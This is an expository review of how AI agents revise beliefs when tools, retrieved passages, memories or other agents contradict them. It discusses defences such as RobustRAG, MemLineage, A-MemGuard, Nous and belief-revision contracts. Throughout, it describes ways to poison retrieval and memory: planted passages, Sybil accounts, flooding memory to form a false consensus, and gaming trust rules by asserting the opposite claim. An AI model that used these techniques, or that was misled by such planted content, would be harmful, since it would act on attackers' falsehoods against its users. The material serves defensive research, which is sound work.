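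Zhao and colleagues tested the threshold by giving three open models multiple-choice questions, Python and a Wikipedia search. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct answer before and after it used a tool. Tools helped when a model's confidence was low, but often did harm when its answer was already correct. In one case, Qwen3-Coder-30B assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct option on a question about how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. Python returned the right number, 98,770, and the model then switched to a wrong option that gave only that number.

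Zhao and colleagues split Qwen3-Coder-30B's updates according to whether the model's confidence exceeded their estimate of the tool's support. When it did, 15.2% of updates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% of the other updates. This contrast exaggerates the effect, because a model that starts out unsure has few correct answers that an update could make wrong. They therefore kept each starting confidence and shuffled the changes among the questions. When confidence exceeded support, the probability of the correct answer fell from above 0.5 to below it in 15.3% of the actual updates. That figure was 6.1% after shuffling, or 10.2% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

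A remaining weakness is that the researchers estimated a tool's support from the average result on similar questions after tool use, so the split partly selects cases in which tools tended to do harm. Across six combinations of estimates, the two groups' rates of harmful changes differed by 6.1 to 11.1 percentage points.

Another experiment changed how the evidence was presented but not its content. The researchers took questions on which a tool had earlier misled a model, selected cases where the model was confident and correct without the tool, and inserted the same misleading clue in four ways.

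| Presentation of the clue | Correct answers abandoned, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Report from an external tool | 49.8% |
| Additional reference information | 44.1% |
| Something the model's earlier reasoning may have missed | 69.2% |
| Report from an external tool, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the models had already gone wrong on these questions. The differences between the rates are more informative, because the clue was identical each time. A designer who asks an agent to reconsider its beliefs by suggesting that it has overlooked something may be giving weak evidence more authority than a tool would have. A warning is easy to add, but on average it left about a fifth of the correct answers unprotected.

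### How an agent could know its own confidence

Every rule that uses a starting credence fails if that credence is wrong. Suppose the assistant says it is 95% confident, but beliefs it holds with that confidence turn out true only 80% of the time. Two reports should then raise its credence in MongoDB to 0.80, and an assistant that waits for a third is too slow to change its belief.

The threshold that Zhao and colleagues prove has the same problem, since an agent can't calculate it for a single question without knowing the correct answer. A model's confidence after using a tool can't replace the threshold, because the model assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to 98.2% of the wrong answers for which the tool's evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the model's conclusion.

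As a partial solution, Zhao and colleagues propose CASE, a method that answers each question once with tools and once without, then compares how concentrated the final probabilities are. If p is the probability given to each of the A options,

certainty = 1 − (−Σ p ln p) / ln A

In its simplest form, CASE chooses the answer with the higher certainty. Certainty ranges from zero, when a model spreads its probability evenly across the options, to one, when it puts all of its probability on a single option. Zhao and colleagues found that CASE was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than an existing method that weights answers by confidence, across 53,184 pairings of a model with a question.

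When the two answers differed, CASE used certainty to choose between them and was right 34% to 39% of the time, depending on the model. Neither answer was right in 42% to 45% of these cases, so when one of the two was correct, CASE chose it about 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Certainty is therefore useful for breaking a tie, but it is a weak basis for deciding that overturning a belief should take exactly three contrary reports.

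An agent with long-term memory can do better by calculating its credence from recorded evidence instead of asking the model for a confidence estimate. If the agent stores the reports behind "database: PostgreSQL" and the reliability of their sources, it can recompute the odds whenever a new report arrives. This also avoids the false boost in confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found when Gemma could see its own earlier answer.

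The assistant can check both figures by counting how often its 95% beliefs proved true and how often each source was right, but small samples limit what this can show. If a source has been right in eight of ten cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. At the bottom of that range its reports are worthless, and near the top a single report would overturn the assistant's belief. A designer may do better with a cautious fixed rule until the assistant has a longer record to count from.

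### Answering from each passage separately

The most developed experiments on corroboration concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. Because the model normally reads all the passages together, one planted passage can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that has the model respond to each passage separately and then combines the responses.

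In the keyword version, the model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know. The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a planted passage can't give a keyword more weight by repeating it. The program then discards the rarer keywords and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest, without showing it the passages again.

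For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a vote. Xiang and colleagues prove that an attacker who plants k′ passages cannot change the result if the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead by more than k′ votes. For example, an attacker who plants one passage among ten cannot change the result if the other nine split six to three. The proof covers every possible attack, including one by someone who knows exactly how the defence works.

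With ten passages and Mistral 7B, a small open model, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. On 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. Real attacks did less damage than this worst case allows. When a planted passage contained hidden instructions, the undefended system's accuracy fell to 5%, while RobustRAG's was 72%. The provable protection fell to zero when five of the ten passages were false, because no guarantee is possible once genuine passages are no longer a majority.

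Accuracy on clean data fell more for longer answers. Biographies written by the same model scored 78.4 out of 100 without the defence and 64.8 with keyword voting, which throws away most of what the passages contain. Isolation also makes it hard to answer questions that require facts from two passages. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, with one planted passage among ten. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how common attacks would have to be for each defence to improve overall accuracy.

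| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacker's answer given | Share of questions attacked at which the defence breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 43% | 51% | – |
| RobustRAG | 55% | 64% | 23% | 50% |
| TrustRAG | 71% | 67% | 19% | 17% |
| RAGSentinel | 61% | 60% | 6% | 47% |

Judged by accuracy alone, RobustRAG and RAGSentinel would be worth using here only if attackers targeted about half of all questions. But an answer chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, and RAGSentinel nearly eliminated such answers. The figures are also rough. Quan and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset, and RobustRAG was more accurate under attack than without one, which suggests some noise.

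The defences in the table compare different things. RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model, and discards passages whose effect is far from that of the majority. It works only while false passages are in the minority, and once four of ten were false, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. TrustRAG relies partly on the model's internal knowledge as an additional source. This helps with well-known facts but would not help the coding assistant, whose model has no prior information about which database this team uses.

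Larger groups of passages make it easier to combine facts but weaken the protection. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved, and look for a group close to most of the others in meaning. If ε passages are false, the groups without any false passage form a majority when

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten passages in groups of two, 28 of the 45 groups are clean if two passages are false, but only 21 if three are. With groups of three, even two false passages are too many. Voting on single passages would tolerate four. On one dataset, with 20% of the passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%.

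*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the loss on clean data. It also answers from each passage separately, then uses another model to find which answers contradict each other. It selects the largest set of passages whose answers are all compatible and gives the answering model their full text together. With GPT-4o-mini, biographies scored 81.0 without a defence, 80.1 with this method and 61.2 with RobustRAG. On recent news, an attack through the top-ranked passage reduced accuracy from 77% to 49% without a defence and from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. If the program detects every contradiction correctly and fewer than half the passages are false, it selects all the true passages and none of the false ones.

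Agreement can also count against honest sources. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes groups of suspiciously similar passages, on the theory that attackers often plant several versions of the same claim. The paper acknowledges that the method may mistakenly remove honest documents that agree closely. The method is also less reliable when there are only a few planted passages.

### One strong document or one possible witness

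Counting sources can give the wrong answer when one source is much more reliable than the rest. Suppose five chat messages, each right 60% of the time, indicate that the project still uses PostgreSQL, while its live configuration file lists MongoDB and such files are right 99.5% of the time. A vote favours PostgreSQL by five to one. By Bayes' rule, the messages have a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.6 for PostgreSQL and the file has a ratio of 199 for MongoDB, so the evidence favours MongoDB by about 26 to 1. It would take 14 such messages to outweigh the file.

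The designer can correct for this by weighting each source by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, but an attacker then needs to forge only the strongest source. A document's likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by its chance of being forged. If 5% of projects that haven't moved contain a forged configuration file, the file's ratio falls from 199 to about 18. If an assistant starts 95% confident in PostgreSQL, the file alone would leave the two databases about equally likely. One more report from a source that is right 80% of the time would raise the probability of MongoDB to 79%.

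Shen and colleagues' results show both effects of weighting. From each set of 50 passages, they drew small samples, choosing higher-ranked passages more often. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on recent news was 72% both without an attack and when the lowest-ranked passage was false, but it fell to 54% when the top-ranked passage was false. RobustRAG, which weights every passage equally, lost only three points when the top-ranked passage was false, but it started from 51%.

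A fact that only one person knows is harder still. If the lead developer moved the database last night and has told nobody else, a rule that requires two sources will reject the developer's correct report until someone else finds out. The f + 1 rule can accept a single report only if f is zero, which means trusting that source completely. Bayes' rule doesn't require a minimum number of reports. If the lead developer is right 98% of the time, one report raises the assistant's credence in MongoDB from 0.05 to 0.72.

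RobustRAG makes an exception for such facts by lowering its keyword threshold when few passages provide an answer, so that rare information isn't lost. With the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least two answers if there are six to ten, but in only one if there are five or fewer. The protection is therefore weakest on obscure questions, where there are the fewest other passages to outweigh a planted one. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can give a reliable answer from the passages alone when false ones outnumber the useful ones.

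An attacker can exploit any such exception by claiming to be the only person who knows. The assistant can test that claim by asking who else would have noticed. Suppose four colleagues have all said nothing, and each had a 50% chance of mentioning a real move and no chance of mentioning one that hadn't happened. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/16, which lowers the credence in MongoDB from 0.72 to 0.14. If they could not have known about the move, their silence is not evidence against it and the credence stays at 0.72. An attacker therefore benefits from saying "We moved last night and it's confidential", because this gives the assistant a reason to expect silence even if the move was real.

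When the assistant can't rule this out, it could run an easily undone test query on the lead developer's word alone, but ask for confirmation through another channel before rewriting forty files.

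## When do several reports count as only one?

Suppose the coding assistant finds ten web pages stating that the project has moved to MongoDB. If ten people checked independently, and each is right 80% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds of a move by about a million. If nine of the pages copied the tenth, all ten together multiply the odds by only four, and the assistant should keep PostgreSQL. An assistant that treats the pages as independent reports will multiply the odds by a million in both cases.

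Often the assistant knows only that a report might be a copy. If the second report copies the first with probability c, and is otherwise independent, then

likelihood ratio of the second report = (c + 0.8 × (1 − c)) / (c + 0.2 × (1 − c))

An even chance of copying lowers this ratio from 4 to 1.5. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) found that dependence among experts who share information can have surprising effects. For example, agreement among many sources can be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. If the reports are equally likely to all come from one original or to all be independent, three matching reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 6.3, but ten have a ratio of only 4.5. Ten independent people who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so complete agreement suggests that they copied.

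### Cascades, false identities and an agent's own notes

People can also repeat one another without meaning to. Suppose developers post in a thread, one after another, which database they think the project uses. Each has seen one clue that is right 80% of the time and has read the earlier posts. If the first two posts agree, they outweigh the third developer's own clue, so she sensibly goes along with them. So does everyone after her, and the rest of the thread adds no information. Economists call this an information cascade. If developers follow their own clue whenever the earlier posts balance out, the group eventually settles on the wrong database about 6% of the time. A majority of 21 developers who answered without seeing one another's posts would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. The assistant can avoid this by asking people separately, or by asking what they saw instead of what they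 concluded.

In the Sybil problem, one party poses as many. An attacker with ten accounts can word ten reports differently and send them at different times. If the accounts have behaved like ordinary, unrelated users for months, their records will also show no unusual agreement until the attack begins. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for coordination in the metadata of memory entries instead of their content. This makes the attack harder, but a real migration may also produce a burst of similar reports within an hour, so the designer still needs to limit who can open an account.

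An agent can also make the copies itself. For example, the assistant might write several notes based on one planted comment and later count them as separate reports. To prevent this, each note needs a record of the report it came from, so that the assistant counts that report only once.

### The effective number of reports

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. A standard formula from survey statistics gives that number. Averaging the errors of n independent sources divides their variance, a measure of spread, by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be under independence. The sources are therefore worth

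effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the sources always make the same mistakes. Ten reports with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. The equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

The formula measures variance, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how far a credence should move. In the example where ten reports had an even chance of sharing one original, r is also 0.5. The formula counts them as 1.8 reports, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 12, but the correct ratio for ten matching reports is 4.5. The formula is better for judging how independent sources are of each other than for updating a belief.

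### Agents built on similar models

Several language models that give the same answer may not be independent sources, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

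Several later papers calculated the correlation between errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checked product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

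| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated from the correlation) |

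Kohli's nine models were right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, compared with about 94% in a simulation where they kept their individual error rates but voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and simulated accuracy, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

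Using models from different companies removes only some of their shared errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time in tests by Hossain and colleagues, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

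Greater independence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy either. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies on their own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

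In these experiments, every model judged the same material. Even three differently trained models will share the error in a planted comment if they all read it. The coding assistant can do better by giving its helpers different evidence. If three copies of one model separately read the configuration file, the hosting bill and the test logs, they may still misread them in similar ways, but a single planted file won't mislead all three.

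### Nous, a memory that weighs its sources

Past errors are no guide to the dependence between an attacker's reports. An alternative is to limit how much any report from an open channel, such as the web, can count. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. For a project's database, it might store 0.95 for PostgreSQL and 0.05 for MongoDB. Each report has a trust level t between 0 and 1, and Nous applies Bayes' rule with these likelihoods:

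likelihood of the report = t, if the reported value is true

likelihood of the report = (1 − t) / (k − 1), if one of the other k − 1 values is true

Singh first tested Nous on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between two people. On 385 questions, replacing the Bayesian update with last-write-wins, where the newest claim overwrites the old one, did not hurt performance. A model that graded the answers accepted 69.6% with the update and 72.5% without it. On a stricter measure of word overlap, Nous scored 36.8 with the update and 36.3 without it. Singh explains that the conversations rarely contained contradictory claims of differing reliability. Nous also gave every statement the same trust, so it mostly followed the latest or most repeated one.

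Singh then had a language model estimate the trust level of each statement from its wording. Confident statements received 0.95 on average, and those hedged with phrases such as "I think" received 0.23. The new test used 60 invented scenarios in which the memory had to return the current value of a fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of scenario | Nous with trust levels | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement |
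|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some false reports | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of the four above | 100 | 67 | 46 | 90 |
| False claims confident, true ones hedged | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

The score of 100 against 67 shows that belief updating helps when the trust levels are informative. In four of the five scenario types, Singh made confident statements usually true, so the test can't show how often wording is a good guide in real conversations. In the fifth type, where wording was a bad guide, Nous got every answer wrong.

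An attacker can choose to write confidently. When Singh worded false claims with phrases like "Confirmed" and "verified", the model gave them an average trust level of 0.96. Nous therefore limits trust according to provenance, the record of where information came from:

trust = the smaller of the channel's trust level and the trust level estimated from the wording

A confident comment on a web page with a trust level of 0.2 then gets a trust level of only 0.2. In a simulation, Singh established a true value with four trusted reports and sent up to 50 false ones through such a channel, with 400 trials for each setting. The attack never succeeded against Nous with this cap. Last-write-wins and a version that based trust on wording alone adopted the false value after the first false report every time. A memory that used majority vote kept the true value after three false reports but not after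 ten.

The cap was tested only on synthetic data, and Singh assigned each channel's trust level by hand, which leaves open how a real agent would set it. The protection held at trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. Attacks also succeeded 100% of the time again when the false content passed through a trusted tool, because the tool's output received the tool's own high trust level.

The cap also blocked true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy in the scenarios with conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54%, with 21% in the noisiest scenarios and 88% in those with few conflicts. Singh showed the same effects in a small coding assistant. Nous didn't accept a planted web claim that the project had "migrated to MongoDB", but the assistant also rejected a genuine correction from a low-trust source. A memory without the cap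 accepted that correction.

### Why the limit lies at 0.5

Singh reports the limit without deriving it. The explanation that follows is not Singh's, but it uses only the likelihoods above. Dividing the first by the second gives the effect of a report on the odds of the value it asserts, compared with any other value:

likelihood ratio = t × (k − 1) / (1 − t)

With two possible values, k is 2 and the ratio is t / (1 − t). At t = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so a report has no effect. At t = 0.2 it is 1/4, so each report of MongoDB makes MongoDB less likely, and fifty false reports multiply the odds of PostgreSQL by 4^50. The 0% success rate therefore follows largely from the rule, which treats a low-trust report as evidence against its own claim.

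If each false report has a trust level above 0.5, enough of them will always outweigh the trusted reports. Suppose each of the four trusted reports has a trust level of 0.9. Overturning them takes 22 false reports at a trust level of 0.6, 44 at 0.55 and 220 at 0.51. An attacker limited to 50 reports would therefore start to succeed at about 0.55, as in Singh's simulation, but an attacker with more reports would succeed at lower levels, down to just above 0.5.

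True reports on a low-trust channel move the belief in the wrong direction for the same reason. If the team has moved to MongoDB, and three developers say so through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, the assistant's credence in MongoDB falls from 0.05 to 0.004. Singh describes such sources as underweighted, but when a belief has only two possible values, Nous treats their reports as evidence for the opposite value.

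An attacker who knew the rule could exploit this by asserting the opposite of what they want the assistant to believe. Three web comments saying that the project still uses PostgreSQL, each with a trust level of 0.2, would lower the assistant's credence in PostgreSQL from 0.95 to 0.23. Singh's simulation covered only attackers who asserted the false value.

The limit also depends on the number of possible values, k, because the ratio equals one when t is 1/k. With three databases under consideration, the limit falls to one third. With six, a report at a trust level of 0.2 has a ratio of 1.25, so enough false reports would eventually succeed. Adding obscure alternatives to the memory could therefore weaken the protection.

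The fault comes from treating low trust as a high chance of being wrong. A random web comment is more likely to be uninformative than reliably false, so its likelihood ratio should be close to one. A designer could treat the whole channel as a single source and give it one small ratio, such as 1.5, however many reports arrive through it. Fifty false comments would then raise the assistant's credence in MongoDB only from 0.05 to 0.07. A true comment would have the same small effect, which might prompt the assistant to check the configuration file but wouldn't make it switch.

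### Tracking information through intermediaries

A cap on one channel fails if information can move to another. For example, the assistant might read a planted web page and save a summary of it as its own note. When it reads the note a week later, the source appears to be the assistant itself. Provenance tracking prevents this by labelling each piece of information with its source and passing that label to everything derived from it. Singh found that the success rate of attacks sent through a trusted tool dropped back to 0% when the content kept the low trust level of its original source. Singh leaves tracking through every tool to future work.

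*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) builds such tracking into an agent's memory. Each entry carries a digital signature that identifies its writer, and is recorded in a log that can be added to but not deleted from unnoticed. The entry also lists the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry. The new entry takes the riskiest label among the earlier entries whose weight exceeds a threshold. An "untrusted" label therefore persists through a chain of summaries of any length, provided the weight at every link exceeds the threshold.

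MemLineage lets the agent recall untrusted notes but checks them when the agent is about to take a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code. It blocks the action if the justification traces back to an untrusted source. The coding assistant could mention a suspicious note about MongoDB but could not use it as a reason to rewrite the database. The system can also sometimes repair an action, for example by replacing an attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill.

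How well this works depends on the weights. The simplest method gives full weight to every entry the agent retrieved, so it misses none of them but also marks harmless notes as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method in which a second model scores each entry's influence, and another that uses the main model's internal attention. To test the effect of weakening links, they scripted weights that started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each summary. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.22, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 loses track of the source. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five steps.

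An entry with no link above the threshold is trusted by default. An attacker who gets the scoring model to give an entry's links low weights can therefore remove its untrusted label. A designer can reverse the default, but this causes more false alarms.

Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack in a simulation without a live model. Signatures alone stopped entries from unknown writers, but not planted experiences or false content that the agent had summarised itself. MemLineage stopped all three. Because each attack followed a fixed script, the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would stop a new attack.

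They also ran a smaller test with live models, in which an agent summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in five of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in two of ten (20%). Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, even without a defence. In a separate test on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, attacks succeeded once without a defence and never with MemLineage. The agent completed its original task in five of the six cases with repair, compared with two without a defence. However, the test supplied the correct bill details as trusted data, whereas a real system would have to obtain and authenticate them.

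### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for disagreement among memories instead of tracing their origins. For each request, the agent retrieves several related memories, usually four, and reasons from each one separately. The system turns each line of reasoning into a chain of linked concepts, discards memories whose chains differ too much from the rest, and stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson to consult before later actions. This can expose a note that looks harmless alone but leads the agent to an unusual conclusion.

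A-MemGuard cut the share of attacks that achieved their final goal against a health-records agent from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retrieval method. For a question-answering agent, the share fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. Wei and colleagues claim reductions of over 95%, which match their figures for retrieving a planted memory from the health records but not for completing the attack. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks in three of four settings, most sharply from 83% to 71%, but raised accuracy on ordinary questions in three of four.

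The method assumes that most of an agent's memories are genuine. Retrieving eight memories instead of four lowered the success rate of one attack from 36% to 4%, because more genuine memories were available for comparison. But an attacker's false memories only need to outnumber the genuine ones retrieved for a particular request, not all those stored. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails against an attack that fills the memory with consistent false entries until they become the consensus.

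MemLineage wouldn't count those entries as support for one another, because it uses their ancestry, not the number that agree. It can't detect a false statement from a trusted source, but A-MemGuard might detect that the statement conflicts with the agent's other memories. An agent could combine the two methods by grouping memories that share an ancestor and giving each group one vote. (EB-MAS, a system for groups of agents, also traces sources to a common root.) Ten summaries of one web page would then count once, but ten web pages that copied the same press release would still count ten times, because the agent's records begin when it reads the pages.

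## What happens when an agent must show evidence before it revises?

An evidence gate can stop an agent from acting on a report by blocking changes that lack the required evidence. Knowing where the report came from doesn't stop the agent. In the designs published in 2026, the evidence can arrive with the message, or come from checks the agent has already run or tests it runs before storing anything. Every gate can also block a true correction if the sender has no evidence in the right form.

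### Logics in which an agent may refuse

The AGM rule of Success requires an agent to accept every new sentence, so the agent cannot demand evidence first. An agent memory that followed the AGM rules strictly would never hold two conflicting notes about the database, but it would also accept every planted note. Keeping old versions of each note would let a developer undo a bad change, though perhaps only after the assistant had acted on it.

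Logicians call revision without Success non-prioritised. In credibility-limited revision, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues set out in 2001, the agent has a set C of sentences it is willing to believe:

revised beliefs = AGM revision by the new sentence, if the sentence is in C

revised beliefs = the old beliefs, if it is not

A weaker rule then replaces success, and the agent either accepts the new sentence or changes nothing. Makinson, who helped develop AGM, had earlier proposed screened revision, in which the agent protects a core of beliefs and refuses whatever contradicts them. A coding assistant could protect "only managers may approve payments" this way.

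These logics specify how a refusal should work but leave the choice of C to the designer. In the basic version, credibility also depends only on the sentence itself. "The project uses MongoDB" is either in C or not, whether it appears in a stranger's comment or in the live configuration file. The coding assistant needs to reject the claim in the comment and accept it in the configuration file, so its rule must depend on the evidence that accompanies a claim.

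### A contract for changing beliefs

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes such a rule for groups of language models that discuss a question with a fixed list of possible answers. A program called the router stores each agent's credences and is the only part of the system that can change them. Agents may send one another any messages, but the router scans those messages for evidence tokens. A token is a record that a program can check, such as the signed output of a tool or a retrieved passage with its source and date.

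Each agent has a contract, published before the discussion starts. It lists triggers, such as "a valid token contradicts the present answer", and gives an update rule for each trigger, an order of priority and a fallback. In every round the router does the following:

1. It collects the tokens in the incoming messages and discards any that fail validation, for example because the signature is wrong.
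2. It finds the highest-priority trigger that the messages and their tokens satisfy.
3. If there is one, it applies that trigger's update rule and logs the tokens that justified the change.
4. If there is none, it applies the fallback.

One suitable fallback makes the agent slightly less sure of everything. With m possible answers and a setting λ of at least 0 and below 1,

new credence = (1 − λ) × old credence + λ / m

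Suppose an agent gives a news claim a credence of 0.60, and λ is 0.1. Another agent writes that everyone knows the claim is false but attaches no evidence, so the fallback lowers the credence to 0.59. In the next round, someone attaches a valid fact-check that contradicts the claim. The contract gives such a token a likelihood ratio of four, so the credence falls to about 0.26 and the agent changes its answer. The log records which token allowed the change.

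Alqithami proves that messages without a valid token can never change an agent's leading answer or raise its confidence in that answer. Every trigger requires at least one valid token, so a round without one satisfies no trigger and the router applies the fallback. The fallback shrinks the gap between any two credences by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged and can't raise the highest. Because this is true of each such round, it holds for any number of them in a row.

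When a round contains evidence and the contract's rules depend only on the set of valid tokens, two sets of messages with the same tokens produce the same update, no matter how many agents wrote them or how confident they sounded. Who talks to whom then matters only because it affects when each token reaches each agent.

The guarantee holds only if the router applies the rules correctly and the list of answers is fixed. It covers only the credences that the router stores. A message the router ignored might still influence the model's next query, so a designer has to make the agent act on the stored belief.

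The guarantee also has a gap when λ is above zero. Empty messages can't change the leading answer, but they can reduce the evidence needed to change it later. The coding assistant starts at 0.95 for PostgreSQL, and one valid token with a likelihood ratio of four would lower this to 0.83. If an attacker first sends four rounds of empty messages, the fallback lowers the credence to 0.795, and the same token then lowers it to 0.49. The assistant switches to MongoDB on evidence that should have left it fairly confident in PostgreSQL. Setting λ to zero, so that the fallback changes nothing, prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

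### How the contract performed

Alqithami's simulations use no language models, so their results depend on assumptions about how agents influence one another. In one, 20 agents exchange opinions for ten rounds with no evidence. Without a contract, the agents average their neighbours' opinions and then become more extreme. When every agent could hear every other, 48.8% of runs ended with all 20 at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. With contracts this never happened, as the proof guarantees. The comparison is weak evidence about real agents, because the simulation's rule for agents without contracts makes them more confident. The contracts also didn't make agents more accurate. Each agent had an even chance of starting with the wrong answer, and under contracts those that did kept it.

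A second simulation compared the contract with a simpler rule, under which agents counted every token they received. There were 25 agents, of whom 25.8% on average were right at first, and five tokens, each labeled with the answer it supported. Each label had a 20% chance of being wrong. Accuracy ended at 91.5% under the simpler rule and under contracts that required one or three tokens for an answer. Requiring all five cut accuracy to 51.1%, because a single wrong label was enough to block a correct change. When the five labels were either all right or all wrong, accuracy was 84.0% under every rule. The contract therefore adds nothing for agents that already ignore messages without evidence, and no threshold protects against an error that all the tokens share.

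Language models change their answers in response to empty talk, as the experiments on conformity showed. Alqithami tested the gate on recorded GPT-4o answers to 3,000 questions from KAIROS, the benchmark on peer pressure. The model was right on 72.4% of questions alone, 67.8% after reading other agents' answers, and 69.8% when it also reflected on its answer. None of the other agents' messages carried a valid token, so the gate restored the first answer every time and accuracy returned to 72.4%. The gate blocked 327 harmful changes, 249 helpful ones, and 121 from one wrong answer to another. This result follows from the rule, and any program that ignored the discussion would produce the same result.

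SciFact gives a better test because the gate could let changes through there. For each scientific claim in SciFact, the system must decide whether published abstracts support it, contradict it or don't settle it. Alqithami gave 200 claims to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The same model, given another prompt, wrote messages that argued against its first answer without giving a checkable source. The contract accepted a new answer only if a second model, the validator, found that a retrieved passage supported it and the answer cited that passage's document. Otherwise the system kept the first answer. The table counts changes from the answers the model gave on its own.

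| Method | Accuracy | Helpful changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0% | – | – |
| Three opposing messages | 23.5% | 38 | 89 |
| Retrieved passages, no messages | 61.5% | 45 | 20 |
| Retrieved passages and three opposing messages | 33.5% | 39 | 70 |
| The same, accepted if the answer cites a retrieved document | 33.5% | 38 | 69 |
| The same, accepted under the contract | 53.0% | 20 | 12 |

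The contract undid much of the harm from the messages, raising accuracy from 33.5% to 53.0%. Its advantage over the model alone is uncertain. There were 20 helpful changes and 12 harmful ones, and an imbalance at least that large would occur about 22% of the time even if the gate made no real difference.

Most of the benefit came from returning to the model's first answer, which the contract did on the 149 of 200 claims where it rejected the new one. When Alqithami had the system fall back instead to the answer the model gave under pressure, accuracy dropped to 29.5%, although the contract accepted the same 51 answers.

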